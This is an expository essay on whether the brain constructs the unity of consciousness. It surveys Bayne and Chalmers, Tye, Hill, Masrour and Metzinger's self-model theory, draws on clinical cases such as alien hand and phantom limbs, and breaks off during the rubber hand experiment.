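# Is the unity of consciousness constructed by the brain? Theories of the self-model and the evidence from divided minds

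## What the unity of consciousness is, and what it would mean for it to be constructed

The unity of consciousness is the way a person's experiences at any moment seem to hang together, as parts of a single experience belonging to a single subject. Philosophers have argued about it since the seventeenth century, and psychologists began studying its apparent breakdowns in the nineteenth. The main disagreement is over where it comes from. Some hold that unity is part of the nature of consciousness, so that a subject whose experiences fail to hang together is impossible, or close to it. Others hold that the brain produces it, perhaps by modelling the whole organism as one self, or perhaps by interpreting its own activity as the work of one self. Both sides use "unity" to mean several things, and evidence about one often has no bearing on another, so these meanings need to be defined first.

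### Kinds of unity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised 2025) starts with a driver called Mary, who is waiting at a red light while a long line of protesters crosses. She runs her fingers around the steering wheel and enjoys its warmth, "Goodnight Irene" is playing on the radio, and she thinks it's a good day.

There is something it is like for Mary to see the protesters, which is how philosophers usually say that her seeing is conscious. There is also something it is like for her to hear the song, and something it is like for her to see the protesters *while* hearing the song. This last fact gives her two experiences *phenomenal unity*. A pedestrian who hears the same song through her open window also has an experience of it, but no one has both his experience of the song and her experience of the protesters.

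Two experiences have *access unity* when their contents are available to the same systems for report, reasoning and action. Bayne and Chalmers (2003) make this precise in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*. Two experiences with contents P and Q are access-unified when the conjunction "P and Q" is available for these uses. Mary does not have to mention the protesters and the song together, as long as she could.

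*Representational unity* is the integration of the contents of experience. Mary sees the colour, shape and motion of the car ahead as features of one object, and she feels the wheel as lying in the same space as the crowd. This kind of unity comes in degrees and can be incomplete even in healthy people. *Higher-Order Thoughts and the Unity of Consciousness* (Friesen, 2014) gives the example of a listener who hears an ambulance siren among tall buildings and at first hears it as having no definite location among the things in view.

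*Subject unity* holds between experiences that belong to the same subject. On its own it is nearly trivial, since all the experiences Mary has at a given time are Mary's by definition. The Unity Thesis is the more interesting claim that, necessarily, all of a subject's experiences at a time are phenomenally unified. Whether this is true depends on what a subject is. Bayne (2010), in *The Phenomenal Field*, the opening chapter of a book defending the thesis, counts subjects by counting human organisms, largely because organisms are easy to count.

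Finally, there is the *unity of self-consciousness*, Mary's consciousness of herself as the one who is seeing, hearing, touching and thinking. Brook (2000), in *Unity of Consciousness*, uses Kant's phrase for this, the "single common subject" of many experiences. It requires much more of a mind than the other kinds do. Brook suspects that the ability to think of oneself as oneself may be restricted to humans and perhaps a few other primates, while simple consciousness of the surroundings is found in much simpler animals and has its own unity. If so, a dog could smell food and hear footsteps in a single experience without ever representing itself as the subject of both.

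In Mary's case all of these occur together, which is why they are easy to confuse. The clearest argument that they are distinct uses an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a quarter of a second. After the letters had vanished, a tone indicated which row the viewer should report. Viewers got 3.3 of the four letters right on average, whichever row they were asked for, so they must have had some access to every row. Yet when Sperling asked for the whole grid, they managed only 4.5 of the twelve letters. Bayne and Chalmers conclude that viewers had access to each row singly but not to all the rows jointly, so access unity failed. They think phenomenal unity survived, because there was still something it was like to see the whole grid, whether as sharp letters or as hazy patches.

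The access half of that argument is fairly strong, though Bayne and Chalmers allow that the act of reporting might destroy access that existed a moment earlier. The phenomenal half rests on plausibility, since nobody can measure phenomenal unity independently of what people report and do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, failures of access remain the strongest behavioural evidence for failures of phenomenal unity, and a theorist who always explains them away leaves very little evidence for settling the debate.

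Representational unity is easier to distinguish from the other kinds of unity. Under some conditions, ordinary viewers see the colour of one shape as belonging to another, and people with certain kinds of brain damage do so persistently. Friesen observes that these people still seem to have one overall experience and do not attribute the misplaced colour to another subject.

### Unity at a time and over time

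Everything so far concerns synchronic unity, the unity of experience at a single moment. Diachronic unity is the unity of experience from one moment to the next. When Mary follows a tune, she hears the last note as coming after the earlier ones. Ordinary memory does not explain this, because if she merely recalled the earlier notes while hearing the last, she ought to experience a chord. Somehow the earlier notes remain available in order. Brook adds that a mind that could not retain what has just passed and relate it to the present could understand single words but not sentences.

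A stream of consciousness is a set of experiences unified both at a time and over time. Friesen's example is the stretch of experience that begins when a person wakes up in the morning. Unity over longer spans, across sleep and years, relies on autobiographical memory, and the philosopher John Locke held that a person's identity extends exactly as far back as that kind of consciousness does. Unity at a time and unity over time can fail separately. In the most common form of dissociative identity disorder, as Brook describes it, distinct identities take turns and do not remember one another's turns, which looks like a break over time. In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres, and the apparent division is at a single time.

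### Seeming unified and being unified

A person also has a sense of unity, an impression or belief of being one subject with one field of experience, which may or may not be accurate. In a later chapter, *Motivating the Unity Thesis*, Bayne calls its introspective form the "unity judgement" and distinguishes it from the Unity Thesis, even though the judgement is his main evidence for the thesis.

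In principle, either can occur without the other. In *The Disunity of Consciousness in Everyday Experience*, Schwitzgebel (2024) describes driving a familiar road while absorbed in a philosophical problem. The driver sees the road, feels the wheel and thinks about the problem, and if asked a moment later, recalls all three experiences together. But remembering them together differs from remembering that they were unified, just as three balls that are together in your hand now need not have been together a moment ago. Schwitzgebel offers this tentatively and admits that the question is hard to settle by introspection, since introspecting may change the experience.

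Conversely, some people with schizophrenia report having thoughts that they believe are someone else's. Bayne and Chalmers think it most plausible that these are the person's own conscious thoughts, wrongly attributed. Such a thought could then belong to the same field of experience as what the person sees and hears, and only the sense of unity would have failed.

### Three claims about construction

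The claim that the brain constructs the unity of consciousness can mean at least three things. The first is that the self is a model, a representation the brain builds that corresponds to no separate inner thing. The second is that the *impression* of being unified is a representation, and it needs explaining whether or not it is true. The third is that brain processes produce the unity of experience itself. Writers shift between these claims, but accepting one leaves the others open.

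Daniel Dennett held a strong version of the claim about the self. He called selves "centers of narrative gravity", which *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) explains as fictional unities produced by the brain's storytelling. He also thought that much of the apparent unity of consciousness is an illusion. This does not follow from his view of the self, as Bayne's position shows. Bayne also ends up thinking of the self in virtual terms, but he argues that human experience really is unified at every moment, and that this is how the mechanisms generating conscious states work in our species.

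David Rosenthal shows that one can hold that our impression of unity is constructed without holding that the self is. In *Unity of Consciousness and the Self* (2003), he takes the "so-called" unity of consciousness to be our compelling sense that all our conscious states belong to one subject. He attributes this sense to our thoughts about our own mental states, which all seem to refer directly to the same "I". But he does not conclude that the self is a model. In *Awareness and Identification of Self*, he holds that the self we are aware of is roughly the living creature that walks, talks, sleeps and eats.

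The claim about experience is also independent of the claim about the impression. Bayne suspects that introspection developed later than the mechanisms that make a creature aware of its body and surroundings, and that these older mechanisms unify experience. If so, a creature could have fully unified experience without any impression of being one subject. Schwitzgebel suggests roughly the reverse, that people represent their remembered experience as unified, though most of the time there may be little or no unity for the brain to produce.

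Unity produced by the brain need not be an illusion. Something is an illusion only if it seems different from how it is. Different parts of the visual system register the colour and shape of a red mug, and the brain has to combine them, but a person looking at the mug really does experience its colour and shape together. The same is true of experiences from different senses. One of Schwitzgebel's readers objected that if introspection puts experiences together, their unity must always be an illusion. Schwitzgebel replied that introspection might really bring them together, and that the only mistake would be to infer that they had been together beforehand. But if the brain's model of the self depicts a single inner owner of experiences and no such owner exists, the model is wrong on that point, however useful it may be.

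"Produced by the brain" also has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, whether experiences are unified depends on what the brain is doing. Nearly everyone except dualists, who take the mind to be something other than matter, can accept this. Even philosophers who think phenomenal unity is primitive, meaning that no other feature of experience explains it, can identify unity with some type of neural state, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Most of the disagreement is about the strong reading, on which some process joins experiences that could have occurred separately. Many philosophers reject this. William James, for one, held that a unified consciousness is a single experience with complicated content and no smaller experiences as parts. If so, the brain might combine a great deal of information on the way to an experience without ever combining experiences.

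### Descartes, Hume and Kant

René Descartes argued in 1641 that the mind is not material because it has no parts, whereas anything material does. When he considered himself as a thinking thing, he could find no parts and took himself to be "clearly one and entire". David Hume, writing in 1739, looked inward and reported no such single thing, only "a bundle of different perceptions". In an appendix, he admitted that something in this account did not fit with the rest of his system, but he never said what it was. One guess is that a bundle theory cannot explain why consciousness strongly appears to be more than a collection of independent items.

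Immanuel Kant gave unity a larger role than either of them. He argued that representations can be mine only if they belong to one self-consciousness, and that tying them together requires concepts such as cause and effect. But he also rejected Descartes's inference from the unity of thought to a soul without parts. It may be mysterious how many components acting together could produce one unified thought, a worry James put in its best-known form a century later with twelve men who each think one word of a sentence. On Brook's reading, Kant replies that it is no less mysterious how a thing without components could do it. The unity of thought therefore shows nothing about what a mind is made of. Kant made a similar point about time. If one subject passed its thoughts on to the next, the continuity would be perfect although no single subject had lasted throughout. His argument leaves room for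 an account in terms of the brain but does not supply one. Brook remarks that the argument for a simple, immaterial mind went on impressing practically everybody until well into the twentieth century.

### Why breakdowns count as evidence

The kinds of unity nearly always occur together in healthy waking adults, so studying such adults is a poor way to find out which kinds depend on which. Disorders, surgery and drugs can remove one kind and leave others. When unity breaks down, the parts must previously have been joined, and the particular damage is a clue to what joined them. Brook distinguishes breakdowns in which unity seems to split, leaving two or more unified centres, from those in which it seems to shatter. His examples of splitting are the split brain and dissociative identity disorder, and his examples of shattering are some severe schizophrenias and dysexecutive syndrome. People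 with dysexecutive syndrome cannot consider two things together. They can't tell that a puzzle piece fits a gap, even when it obviously does, and they can't crack an egg into a hot pan.

If a patient can no longer report two things jointly after a nerve bundle is severed, then joint report depended on that bundle, but it takes a further argument to show that phenomenal unity did too. Bayne relies on this gap. According to *The Unity of Consciousness*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accepts that the disorders involve failures of access unity, representational unity and the unity of self-consciousness, but insists that phenomenal unity survives in all of them. Altered states raise the same problem. Someone who reports that the self vanished while sights and sounds went on may have lost the sense of unity, or the unity of self-consciousness, but kept a single field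 of experience throughout.

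## The case that unity belongs to consciousness itself

It is easy to imagine having a headache without hearing a trumpet, or hearing a trumpet while somebody else has a headache. It is much harder to imagine one person having the headache and hearing the trumpet at the same moment without there being anything it is like to have the two together. Bayne and Chalmers think this difficulty, which can feel like an incoherence, is much of the reason to believe that experience has to be unified. They don't regard it as proof, because some scenarios that nobody can imagine may still be possible. But if they are right, it is a mistake for a theory to start with separate experiences and then look for what joins them.

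### One experience that includes the others

On their account, Mary's experiences of seeing the protesters and hearing the song are unified because she also has a more complex experience that includes both. They call this relation *subsumption*. They leave the notion partly intuitive but offer a rough test: one experience subsumes another if having both feels no different to the subject from having the first alone. Mary's experience of the whole scene subsumes her hearing of the song because the song is already in it. The test also implies that every experience subsumes itself. Mary's *total conscious state* is the one that subsumes every experience she has at the time.

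Bayne and Chalmers hold that whenever a subject has several experiences at once, there is also an experience of having them all. If Mary is seeing and hearing, she is by definition in the combined state of seeing and hearing, but it doesn't follow that this combined state is itself an experience. Beliefs don't always combine in this way, since someone with a compartmentalised mind can believe one thing and separately believe its opposite without believing the contradiction. Bayne and Chalmers think experiences differ from beliefs in this respect.

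If consciousness is necessarily unified, some well-known theories of consciousness are false. On Rosenthal's theory, a mental state is conscious when its subject has a suitable thought about being in it. A person could think "I am in pain" and think "I am hearing a trumpet" without thinking "I am in pain and hearing a trumpet". The pain and the hearing would then both be conscious but not unified. Bayne and Chalmers raise the same problem for theories on which a state is conscious when its content is available for use by the rest of the mind, since two contents can each be available when their conjunction is not. A defender of such a theory can reply that experience need not be unified, but this means giving up a strong intuition. Rosenthal, who writes of the "so-called" unity of consciousness, may be willing to do so.

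In *Phenomenal Unity*, the second chapter of his 2010 book, Bayne treats subsumption as the relation of part to whole. Two experiences are phenomenally unified because they are parts of a single experience. Your headache and your hearing of the trumpet are unified in this way, but your hearing of the trumpet and your neighbour's are not, because no single experience contains both.

To count experiences, Bayne distinguishes them by whose they are, when they occur, and what they are like. The experience of tasting a strawberry includes an experience of tanginess and one of sweetness, and is itself part of a larger experience, and so on up to the whole field. A day's stream of consciousness is not a single experience on this scheme, because there is no one thing it is like to have all of it. Bayne also accepts the odd result that if you watch an ant crawl across your skin while feeling it crawl,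 you have one experience of its motion, supported by two streams of perceptual processing, rather than separate visual and tactile experiences. More generally, nobody can have two exactly similar experiences at once, a consequence he relies on later.

Describing consciousness as having parts suggests that the brain makes experiences separately and then puts them together. The philosopher John Searle objected to "building block" models for this reason and proposed that we think of seeing a screen or hearing a brook as changes in a conscious field that already exists. Bayne agrees with much of this, but he points out that something can have parts without being built from them. He thinks the whole field is more fundamental than the experiences it contains.

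Barry Dainton starts with the many experiences and a relation of being experienced together, which he calls *co-consciousness*. He thinks nothing more basic explains this relation, and the 2017 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that he considers it a better starting point than subsumption. On his view, Mary's experiences are unified because they are co-conscious with one another, and there is no need to analyse this in terms of a larger experience. Christopher Hill objects that, by Occam's razor, we should accept an unanalysable relation only if it explains more than its rivals do, and that it isn't clear this one does. The objection has some force, but it also applies to Bayne and Chalmers, who do not define subsumption in other terms.

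### Whether a unified experience has parts

The philosopher Michael Tye shares James's view that Mary has only one experience, whose many contents include the protesters, the song and the warm wheel. For Tye, this experience lasts from when she wakes until she next loses consciousness. What we call her visual experience is like a region of a cloud. The region is made of water droplets but isn't usually a cloud itself.

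Bayne replies that experiences are events, and events often contain events of the same kind, as when a battle or a traffic jam contains smaller ones. He adds that if you have a headache in the morning and another in the evening, it is natural to say you had two headache experiences that day. Tye can call these two "stages" of one experience, but Bayne thinks such stages differ from experiences only in name.

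James's argument that experiences can't have experiences as parts goes through the example of the twelve men, each thinking of one word of a sentence. However close together they stand, "nowhere will there be a consciousness of the whole sentence." One way to set out the reasoning is this:

1. Putting experiences side by side produces only a collection of experiences.
2. For a unified experience to have experiences as parts, something would have to join them into more than a collection while leaving each of them the experience it was.
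3. Nothing can do this. When experiences fuse, a new experience takes their place.
4. So a unified experience doesn't contain other experiences.

James accordingly treated consciousness of the whole alphabet as a "twenty-seventh fact" that replaces the experiences of the twenty-six letters rather than adding them up. The argument's weak point is the third premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that James gives no independent reason for it, and that phenomenal unity might be a relation that joins experiences while leaving them distinct.

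The example may also get some of its force from involving twelve *men*. Read this way, the argument is that combining experiences would mean combining their subjects into a new subject, which is impossible. But Mary's seeing and hearing belonged to Mary from the start, so nobody needs to combine subjects. The argument is more troubling for panpsychists who hold that tiny experiences in fundamental particles add up to human ones.

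Bayne instead replies that the example concerns representational unity, while his account is only of phenomenal unity. He agrees that twelve experiences of words don't amount to an experience of a sentence, just as hearing notes isn't yet hearing a melody. This doesn't fully answer the example, because the twelve men lack phenomenal unity too. There is nothing it is like to have all twelve thoughts, even as a jumble. Bayne's account correctly implies this, since no experience has the twelve thoughts as parts, but it doesn't explain why Mary has such an experience and the row of men doesn't.

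Tye's regress argument has a different target, the idea that phenomenal unity is a relation between experiences at all:

1. Suppose that phenomenal unity is a relation between experiences, say a pain, a sound and a taste.
2. The subject must experience this relation. Otherwise there would be nothing it is like for the pain, the sound and the taste to be unified.
3. If the subject experiences the relation, it has a phenomenal character of its own.
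4. This extra character must be unified with the pain, the sound and the taste.
5. Unifying it with them takes a further relation, which the subject must also experience, and so on without end.
6. So phenomenal unity is not a relation between experiences.

One could stop the regress at the fifth step by supposing that the experience of unity binds itself to the others, but Bayne sees no reason why some experiences should have this power and others not. Hill once rejected the third step by positing a "ghostly" element in consciousness whose only feature was its ability to unite sensations, but he later gave this up. Bayne rejects the second step. He holds that unity affects what experience is like, but as a way of having experiences, not as a further thing experienced. A chord sounds different from the same notes played one at a time, yet it contains no extra note. This seems to be the right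 reply. It also helps Tye, who holds that sounds and tastes are unified by entering into the same content. A similar regress threatens his view, because if the subject had to experience their being together in that content, this experience too would need unifying with the rest.

Tye also argues that his opponents' view rules out a total experience. If two experiences are unified only when a larger one subsumes them, then Mary's hearing of the song and her total experience could be unified only by a still larger experience. But every experience subsumes itself, so the total experience can subsume both, and no larger one is needed.

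The dispute over whether experiences have parts matters less than it first appears to. Even if James and Tye are right, Mary's one experience still has a visual aspect and an auditory aspect, and we can still ask why these belong together when her experience and the pedestrian's do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists could restate Bayne's and Dainton's accounts in terms of slices of one experience. Bayne puts the whole before the parts and Tye denies that there are experiential parts, but they agree that Mary's experience is not assembled from smaller ones that were there first.

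### The Unity Thesis and the argument from introspection

The exact Unity Thesis in *The Phenomenal Field* is that, necessarily, for any conscious subject and any time, a single conscious state subsumes all the conscious states the subject has at that time. The relevant time is when the experiences occur, not the time they are about. If you decide at nine o'clock to buy airline tickets at noon, your decision is about noon, but it isn't unified with your experience of buying the tickets.

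The word "necessarily" has changed its meaning between versions of the thesis. In 2003, Bayne and Chalmers suggested that the thesis might be a deep conceptual truth. By 2010, Bayne denied that the necessity was conceptual, metaphysical or even grounded in the laws of nature. He allows that new surgery or further evolution could perhaps divide a stream of consciousness, and that other species may already have divided ones. He claims only that we have no good reason to think this has ever happened to a human being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "biological necessity", meaning that unified experience is part of the design specification of the human animal, much as having two lungs is.

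This makes the thesis easier to defend but less interesting. A design specification can hold despite exceptions, as the one for lungs does. So even if split-brain patients had two streams of consciousness, which Bayne denies, the thesis could be true in the biological sense. But his stronger claim, that human beings never have disunified experiences, would be false. Neither version makes unity part of the nature of consciousness itself. Farid Masrour, a philosopher who defends a rival account, presses this point in *Unity, Mereology and Connectivity* by asking how surgery could separate consciousness and unity if they are so closely tied.

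Bayne's caution fits his view that trying to imagine disunity tells us little about whether it is possible. In *partial unity*, a sight is unified with a sound and also with a pain, but the sound and the pain are not unified with each other. Nobody seems able to imagine this from the inside. Imagining the sight with the sound, and then the sight with the pain, gives only two unified experiences in a row. Bayne thinks we should expect to fail, because imagining an experience from the inside means putting oneself into a state with the same structure, and a unified subject can't put itself into a partially unified state. This failure no more shows that partial unity is impossible than our failure to imagine being a bat shows that there is nothing it is like to be one. He thinks partial unity is inconceivable only in the weak sense that we fail to see that it is possible, not in the stronger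 sense that we seem to see that it is impossible.

If one defined a subject as whatever has a single phenomenal field, the unity thesis would be true by definition. Bayne avoids this by treating human beings as the subjects. *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) rejects this choice and argues that every plausible definition makes the thesis trivial. Bayne and Chalmers had already noted that tying subjects to fields might explain why two fields would mean two subjects, but would not explain why experience comes in unified fields at all.

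Since imagination isn't enough to support the thesis, Bayne's positive argument for it relies mainly on introspection. *Motivating the Unity Thesis* presents the argument in three steps. You attend to your experience and judge that everything in it is unified. You infer that other people's experience has the same structure. Then you infer that experience has this structure even when nobody is attending to it.

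The middle step generalises from a single case, which is often unreliable. Liking Vegemite gives you no reason to think that everybody likes it. But if a substance poisons you, it will probably poison other people, because human bodies are alike in the relevant ways. Bayne thinks the structure of consciousness is more like susceptibility to poison, since it probably depends on deep and stable features of the mind. You can also ask other people what they find. He admits, however, that the argument has little force for infants and people with brain injuries, where we have to rely on behaviour. These are some of the cases where the thesis is most disputed.

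The danger in the last step is that introspection may unify experiences that were separate a moment before. He compares this to the light in a refrigerator, which is on whenever you open the door to check. He answers that we have reason to suspect the refrigerator, because we know why someone would design it that way, but no comparable reason to suspect introspection. This answer is weaker than it sounds, because introspection does involve bringing things together in attention and memory, and it might do so in Schwitzgebel's case of the absent-minded driver.

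Even the initial judgement is open to question. Masrour doubts that anyone can take in a whole phenomenal field in one act of introspection, given the limits of working memory. The philosopher Susan Hurley raised the possibility of a person with two streams of consciousness whose contents are exactly the same. That person would judge their experience to be unified, as someone with one stream would, but would be wrong. Bayne replies that such a person is impossible because, on his way of counting experiences, one subject can't have two exactly similar ones at once. Someone who instead distinguished experiences by the neural events behind them could allow duplicates. Bayne's fallback is that we have no reason to think duplication is widespread in ordinary people.

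### Doubts about the total experience

Hill reports that he can't find, by introspection, an experience that includes all his others. Bayne says that we can find one, and it is hard to see how either could persuade the other. A second objection, which doesn't rely on introspection, is that if an experience's identity depends partly on its object, a total experience would need a total object, and there probably isn't anything that includes the protesters, the song and Mary's good mood in the way this requires.

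Hill concludes that "unity" names several relations. Two experiences may be unified because a person can introspect them together, because their contents are integrated, because they present features of one object, because their contents are jointly accessible, or because of how attention relates them. These relations resemble one another but have no common nature. On this *multiple relations theory*, no single relation unifies consciousness, and a disorder could abolish some of the relations while leaving the rest. The theory fits the variety of the clinical cases well. But Hill argues against particular accounts, mainly Bayne's and Tye's, and another general account might succeed even if those fail.

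A more serious problem for the part-whole account is that it may presuppose what it is meant to explain. On a liberal view of parts and wholes, any two things make up a third, so your headache and your neighbour's hearing of the trumpet make up an object, even though they aren't unified. Bayne must therefore require that the whole be an *experience*, which he explains by appeal to our intuitive grasp of a phenomenal field. But grasping that Mary has one field seems to be just grasping that her experiences are unified. Masrour asks whether experiences are unified because they are parts of one whole, or make up one whole because they are unified. Bayne gives no rule for when experiences form a whole that would settle this.

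Masrour's alternative explains unity by the connections between individual experiences. Someone who hears a noise and sees an engine can also hear the noise as coming from the engine. Experiencing such a relation between two objects connects the experiences of those objects. According to the *connectivity account*, a set of experiences is unified because all of its members are connected, either directly or through a chain of connected experiences. Masrour compares this with a view of space on which places belong to one space because there is a distance between any two of them, not because a single container holds them all.

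This account explains unity by something other than unity, which the part-whole account may fail to do. But there may not always be enough connections. Bayne and Chalmers point out that a feeling of melancholy doesn't seem to be located anywhere, so it isn't obvious what relation you experience between it and a bird singing outside. Masrour assumes that we can experience a very rich set of relations, and admits that this is controversial. If you can feel melancholy and hear the bird together without experiencing any relation or chain of relations between them, the account is wrong.

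Masrour also replaces the Unity Thesis with a claim that doesn't mention subjects. He calls it *pure extrinsic unity*, and it says that, necessarily, every experience is unified with some other experience that is neither a part of it nor a whole containing it. This implies that no creature could have just one simple sensation, a possibility that Bayne and Chalmers don't find obviously objectionable. But a human being could still have two streams of consciousness, as long as every experience in each stream was unified in this way with another in the same stream. So unity could belong to the nature of consciousness even if some people had divided minds. Masrour's claim is therefore closer than Bayne's thesis about human beings to the idea that unity belongs to consciousness itself.

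### What this leaves for the brain to do

None of these views requires unity to be independent of the brain. Bayne assumes that neural states ground conscious ones, and holds that the mechanisms of consciousness generate only experiences that are already parts of a single field. He therefore has to deny that separate brain areas each produce a small experience, which another process then joins together. Activity in the visual area V4 may explain why a person experiences shape rather than something else, but he remarks that a slice of V4 in a test tube would have no experience of shape, however much current ran through it.

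The brain still has to combine colours and shapes into objects. In visual agnosia, a disorder of object recognition, this integration fails, but Bayne thinks that patients still experience together the features that are not assigned to objects. On his view, explaining how the brain binds colours to shapes would not by itself explain phenomenal unity.

His reply to Tye also implies that phenomenal unity isn't a representation. If unity is a way of having experiences, the brain can produce it without representing it. So evidence that the brain's self-model is inaccurate or can break down would not be enough to show that phenomenal unity is an illusion.

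But the view does little to explain how the brain gives rise to unified consciousness. Bayne and Chalmers argue that explanations based on information integration or serial processing face two problems. It isn't clear why these processes would yield phenomenal unity and not just access unity, and a brain could presumably fail to work in the required way, in which case unity would not be necessary. Their own suggestion, which they call highly speculative, is that total conscious states are basic in nature, as a quantum wavefunction is basic in physics despite its complex structure. This would explain why there are no separate experiences that need to be joined. But it would not tell us which brain processes belong to the same total state, and without knowing that, we can't say how many total states a brain has after a surgeon cuts the connection between its halves.

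## Metzinger's theory that the self is a model the brain does not recognise as one

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger agrees with Descartes that people experience themselves as single, indivisible things, but he thinks the experience is misleading. In *Précis* (2005), a summary of his book *Being No One* (2003), he concludes, "No such things as selves exist in the world." Organisms exist, and some have conscious models of themselves, but an organism is not a self, and neither is a model, which is only a complex brain state.

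Metzinger uses "self" to mean an independent entity with an unchanging core that nothing can divide. He denies that such an entity exists, but not that there are people or that it feels like something to be one. In a summary for non-philosophers, he says that the experience of being a self does exist, along with its constantly changing contents. His self-model theory is meant to explain how an organism without a self could have that experience.

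### How a model comes to feel like a self

Metzinger (2004), in *The Subjectivity of Subjective Experience*, names three features of ordinary experience that need explaining. *Mineness* is the sense of ownership. Mary, the driver at the red light, experiences both the hands on the wheel and the thought that it's a good day as her own. *Selfhood* is her sense of being someone, and the same person over time, which she has before she reflects on it. *Perspectivalness* is a feature of her experience as a whole, which is arranged around her as its centre.

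The explanation starts with the organism's representation of itself as a whole. This self-model combines input from the body with the brain's constantly revised guesses about the body's state. Some parts, such as those that help regulate the body's chemistry, never become conscious. The conscious part contains a person's present bodily sensations, emotions and thinking. The brain activates it on waking and in dreams.

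In Metzinger's account of mineness, people experience as their own whatever the brain integrates into the conscious self-model. If integration fails, something that happens in a person's own brain can seem to come from outside. He cites a 68-year-old woman whose stroke damaged part of the corpus callosum. Her left hand choked her while she slept, unbuttoned her gown, and fought with her right hand when she answered the phone. She said it was as if someone "from the moon" controlled it. The movements clearly had goals, and she still felt that the arm was hers, but she had no experience of deciding to move it. *Being No One* (Metzinger, 2004), a lecture named after his book, describes the opposite error in a psychiatric patient who stood at a window all day, believing they were making the sun move.

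Metzinger argues that the self-model forms the centre of experience because, unlike the brain's models of cups and other people, it has a permanent source of input from inside the body. This input anchors experience, and weightlessness makes it unreliable. Astronauts who have been weightless for some time lose the feeling of which end of their body is up. A colleague can restore that feeling by touching the sole of the astronaut's foot, or reverse it by tapping the astronaut's head.

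Some of the anchor may be innate. Case studies by the psychologist Ronald Melzack indicate that at least 20 per cent of people born without a limb feel a phantom one, as do half of those who lost a limb before the age of six. The neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran treated a man called Philip, whose phantom arm had been frozen for years, by placing a mirror so that the reflection of his good arm appeared where the missing one would be. Philip felt the phantom move when he moved both arms together, but it froze again when he closed his eyes. Metzinger comments that what moved was the self-model.

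### Transparency

Many machines model themselves, but presumably none has a sense of being someone. Metzinger acknowledges that critics could accuse him of cheating by calling such a representation a *self*-model when it is only a model of a system. He argues that the difference lies in transparency, meaning that the system does not recognise the model as a model.

A conscious representation is transparent when the earlier stages of the processing behind it are unavailable to attention. When Mary sees a red light, for example, she cannot find the activity in her visual cortex that produces the experience, however closely she attends to the light, so she seems to be in direct contact with it. Her experience could be exactly the same if she were hallucinating the light. Transparency in this sense is a lack of information, unlike Descartes's idea that the mind is fully accessible to itself.

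Transparency comes in degrees. The more of the earlier processing behind a representation a person can attend to, the more *opaque* it is, meaning that they can experience it as a representation. Sight and touch are almost always transparent. Deliberate thought is mostly opaque. If Mary thinks the march will be over in five minutes, she is aware that she might be wrong. Emotions can shift between transparent and opaque. Trusting someone can feel like simply seeing that they are trustworthy, until they let you down and you realise that your picture of them was mistaken. A person's whole experienced world can also become partly opaque, as when everything looks unreal just after a traffic accident. In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows that the entire scene is a dream but still experiences their own self as completely real.

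Metzinger then applies this to the self-model. Its bodily part is fully transparent, so the organism cannot experience it as a model and takes its content to be a real thing, namely itself. He thinks there was little evolutionary pressure against this error and some in its favour. An organism that modelled itself modelling itself, and so on, would use up its resources in an endless regress, and a transparent self-model prevents this. His theory also predicts that if the whole self-model became opaque, the feeling of being someone would disappear.

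Transparency can explain why the content of the self-model seems real, but it can't fully explain why that content seems to be *me*. Mary's representation of the traffic light is transparent too, and she doesn't take herself to be a traffic light. The rest of the explanation has to be that the self-model represents the whole organism and draws on a constant supply of bodily signals. Metzinger claims that once an organism meets the other conditions for consciousness, a transparent self-model must produce a feeling of selfhood. His cases support only the weaker claim that the feeling changes when the model does. A critic can accept this and still ask why having the model should feel like being someone.

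### The first-person perspective

A transparent self-model gives a person the sense of being someone, but people also experience themselves as doing things, such as looking, listening and deciding. Metzinger explains this with a further model, which represents the organism as directed at an object. One of his examples of its content is "I am someone currently hearing the sound of the refrigerator behind me". The represented object keeps changing, while the represented subject stays fairly constant and gives experience its stable centre.

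This model is greatly simplified. Mary seems to see the protesters with her own eyes, and she is not aware of her visual cortex's role. According to Metzinger, a first-person perspective is the experience of having this relation between subject and object represented transparently. The object can also be another person's attention, as when Mary watches a policeman watching the crowd, or her own self-model, as when she thinks about herself.

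Metzinger sums up by saying that we constantly confuse ourselves with the content of our self-models. He then points out that this can't be literally true, because only something capable of knowledge can be confused, and there is nobody inside to be fooled. He concludes that the conscious self is "an illusion which is no one's illusion". This seems to go too far. In *Reply to Gallagher*, Metzinger (2006) tells the philosopher Shaun Gallagher that "I" refers to the whole system, including its brain, body, history and social context. Mary is such a system, so if she believes that she has an indivisible core, she is the one who is mistaken.

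### Which kind of unity the theory explains

Metzinger explains the unified world of experience first and treats the self-model as a part of it. He does not claim that experience is unified because a single self-model owns all of it. The simplest consciousness he can describe, which he calls "selfless snapshot consciousness", is the presence of one unified world with no self in it and no point of view, though he doubts that any creature is actually like this.

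Metzinger needs a separate account of how the world-model is unified, and he gives one in two parts. First, the contents of consciousness are available to attention, thought, speech and action at the same time, which is close to access unity. Second, they are parts of a whole, with colours belonging to objects and objects to scenes, and they lose something essential if we describe them as separate items in a set. This second point is close to Bayne's view.

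For a physical basis, Metzinger draws on a hypothesis of the neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi. They proposed that at any moment, some large group of neurons in the cortex and thalamus interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. The membership of this group changes within fractions of a second. Metzinger suggests that when a person experiences the world as coherent, they are experiencing the strength of the correlations within the group. Bayne and Chalmers's objection that integration may yield only access unity applies here too. Metzinger also says only that there will *typically* be one largest group, so on his account unified experience depends on how a brain happens to be organised.

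The self-model adds a single subject to whom everything in the world-model appears. This would explain the unity of self-consciousness and much of the sense of unity, but losing the self-model need not divide the field of experience. Metzinger thinks consciousness sometimes continues with no experienced self at all, in severe depersonalisation and in some religious experiences.

### Rubber hands and displaced bodies

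If the bodily self is a transparent model, suitable input should be able to make it inaccurate, and the inaccurate model should feel just as real. Botvinick and Cohen (1998), in *Rubber Hands 'Feel' Touch That Eyes See*, seated ten people with their left arm hidden behind a screen and a life-sized rubber left hand on a table in front of them. The experimenters stroked the rubber hand and the hidden hand with two small paintbrushes for ten minutes, matching the timing as closely as they could. Participants reported that they seemed to feel the touch of the brush they could see, and some said the rubber hand felt like their own.

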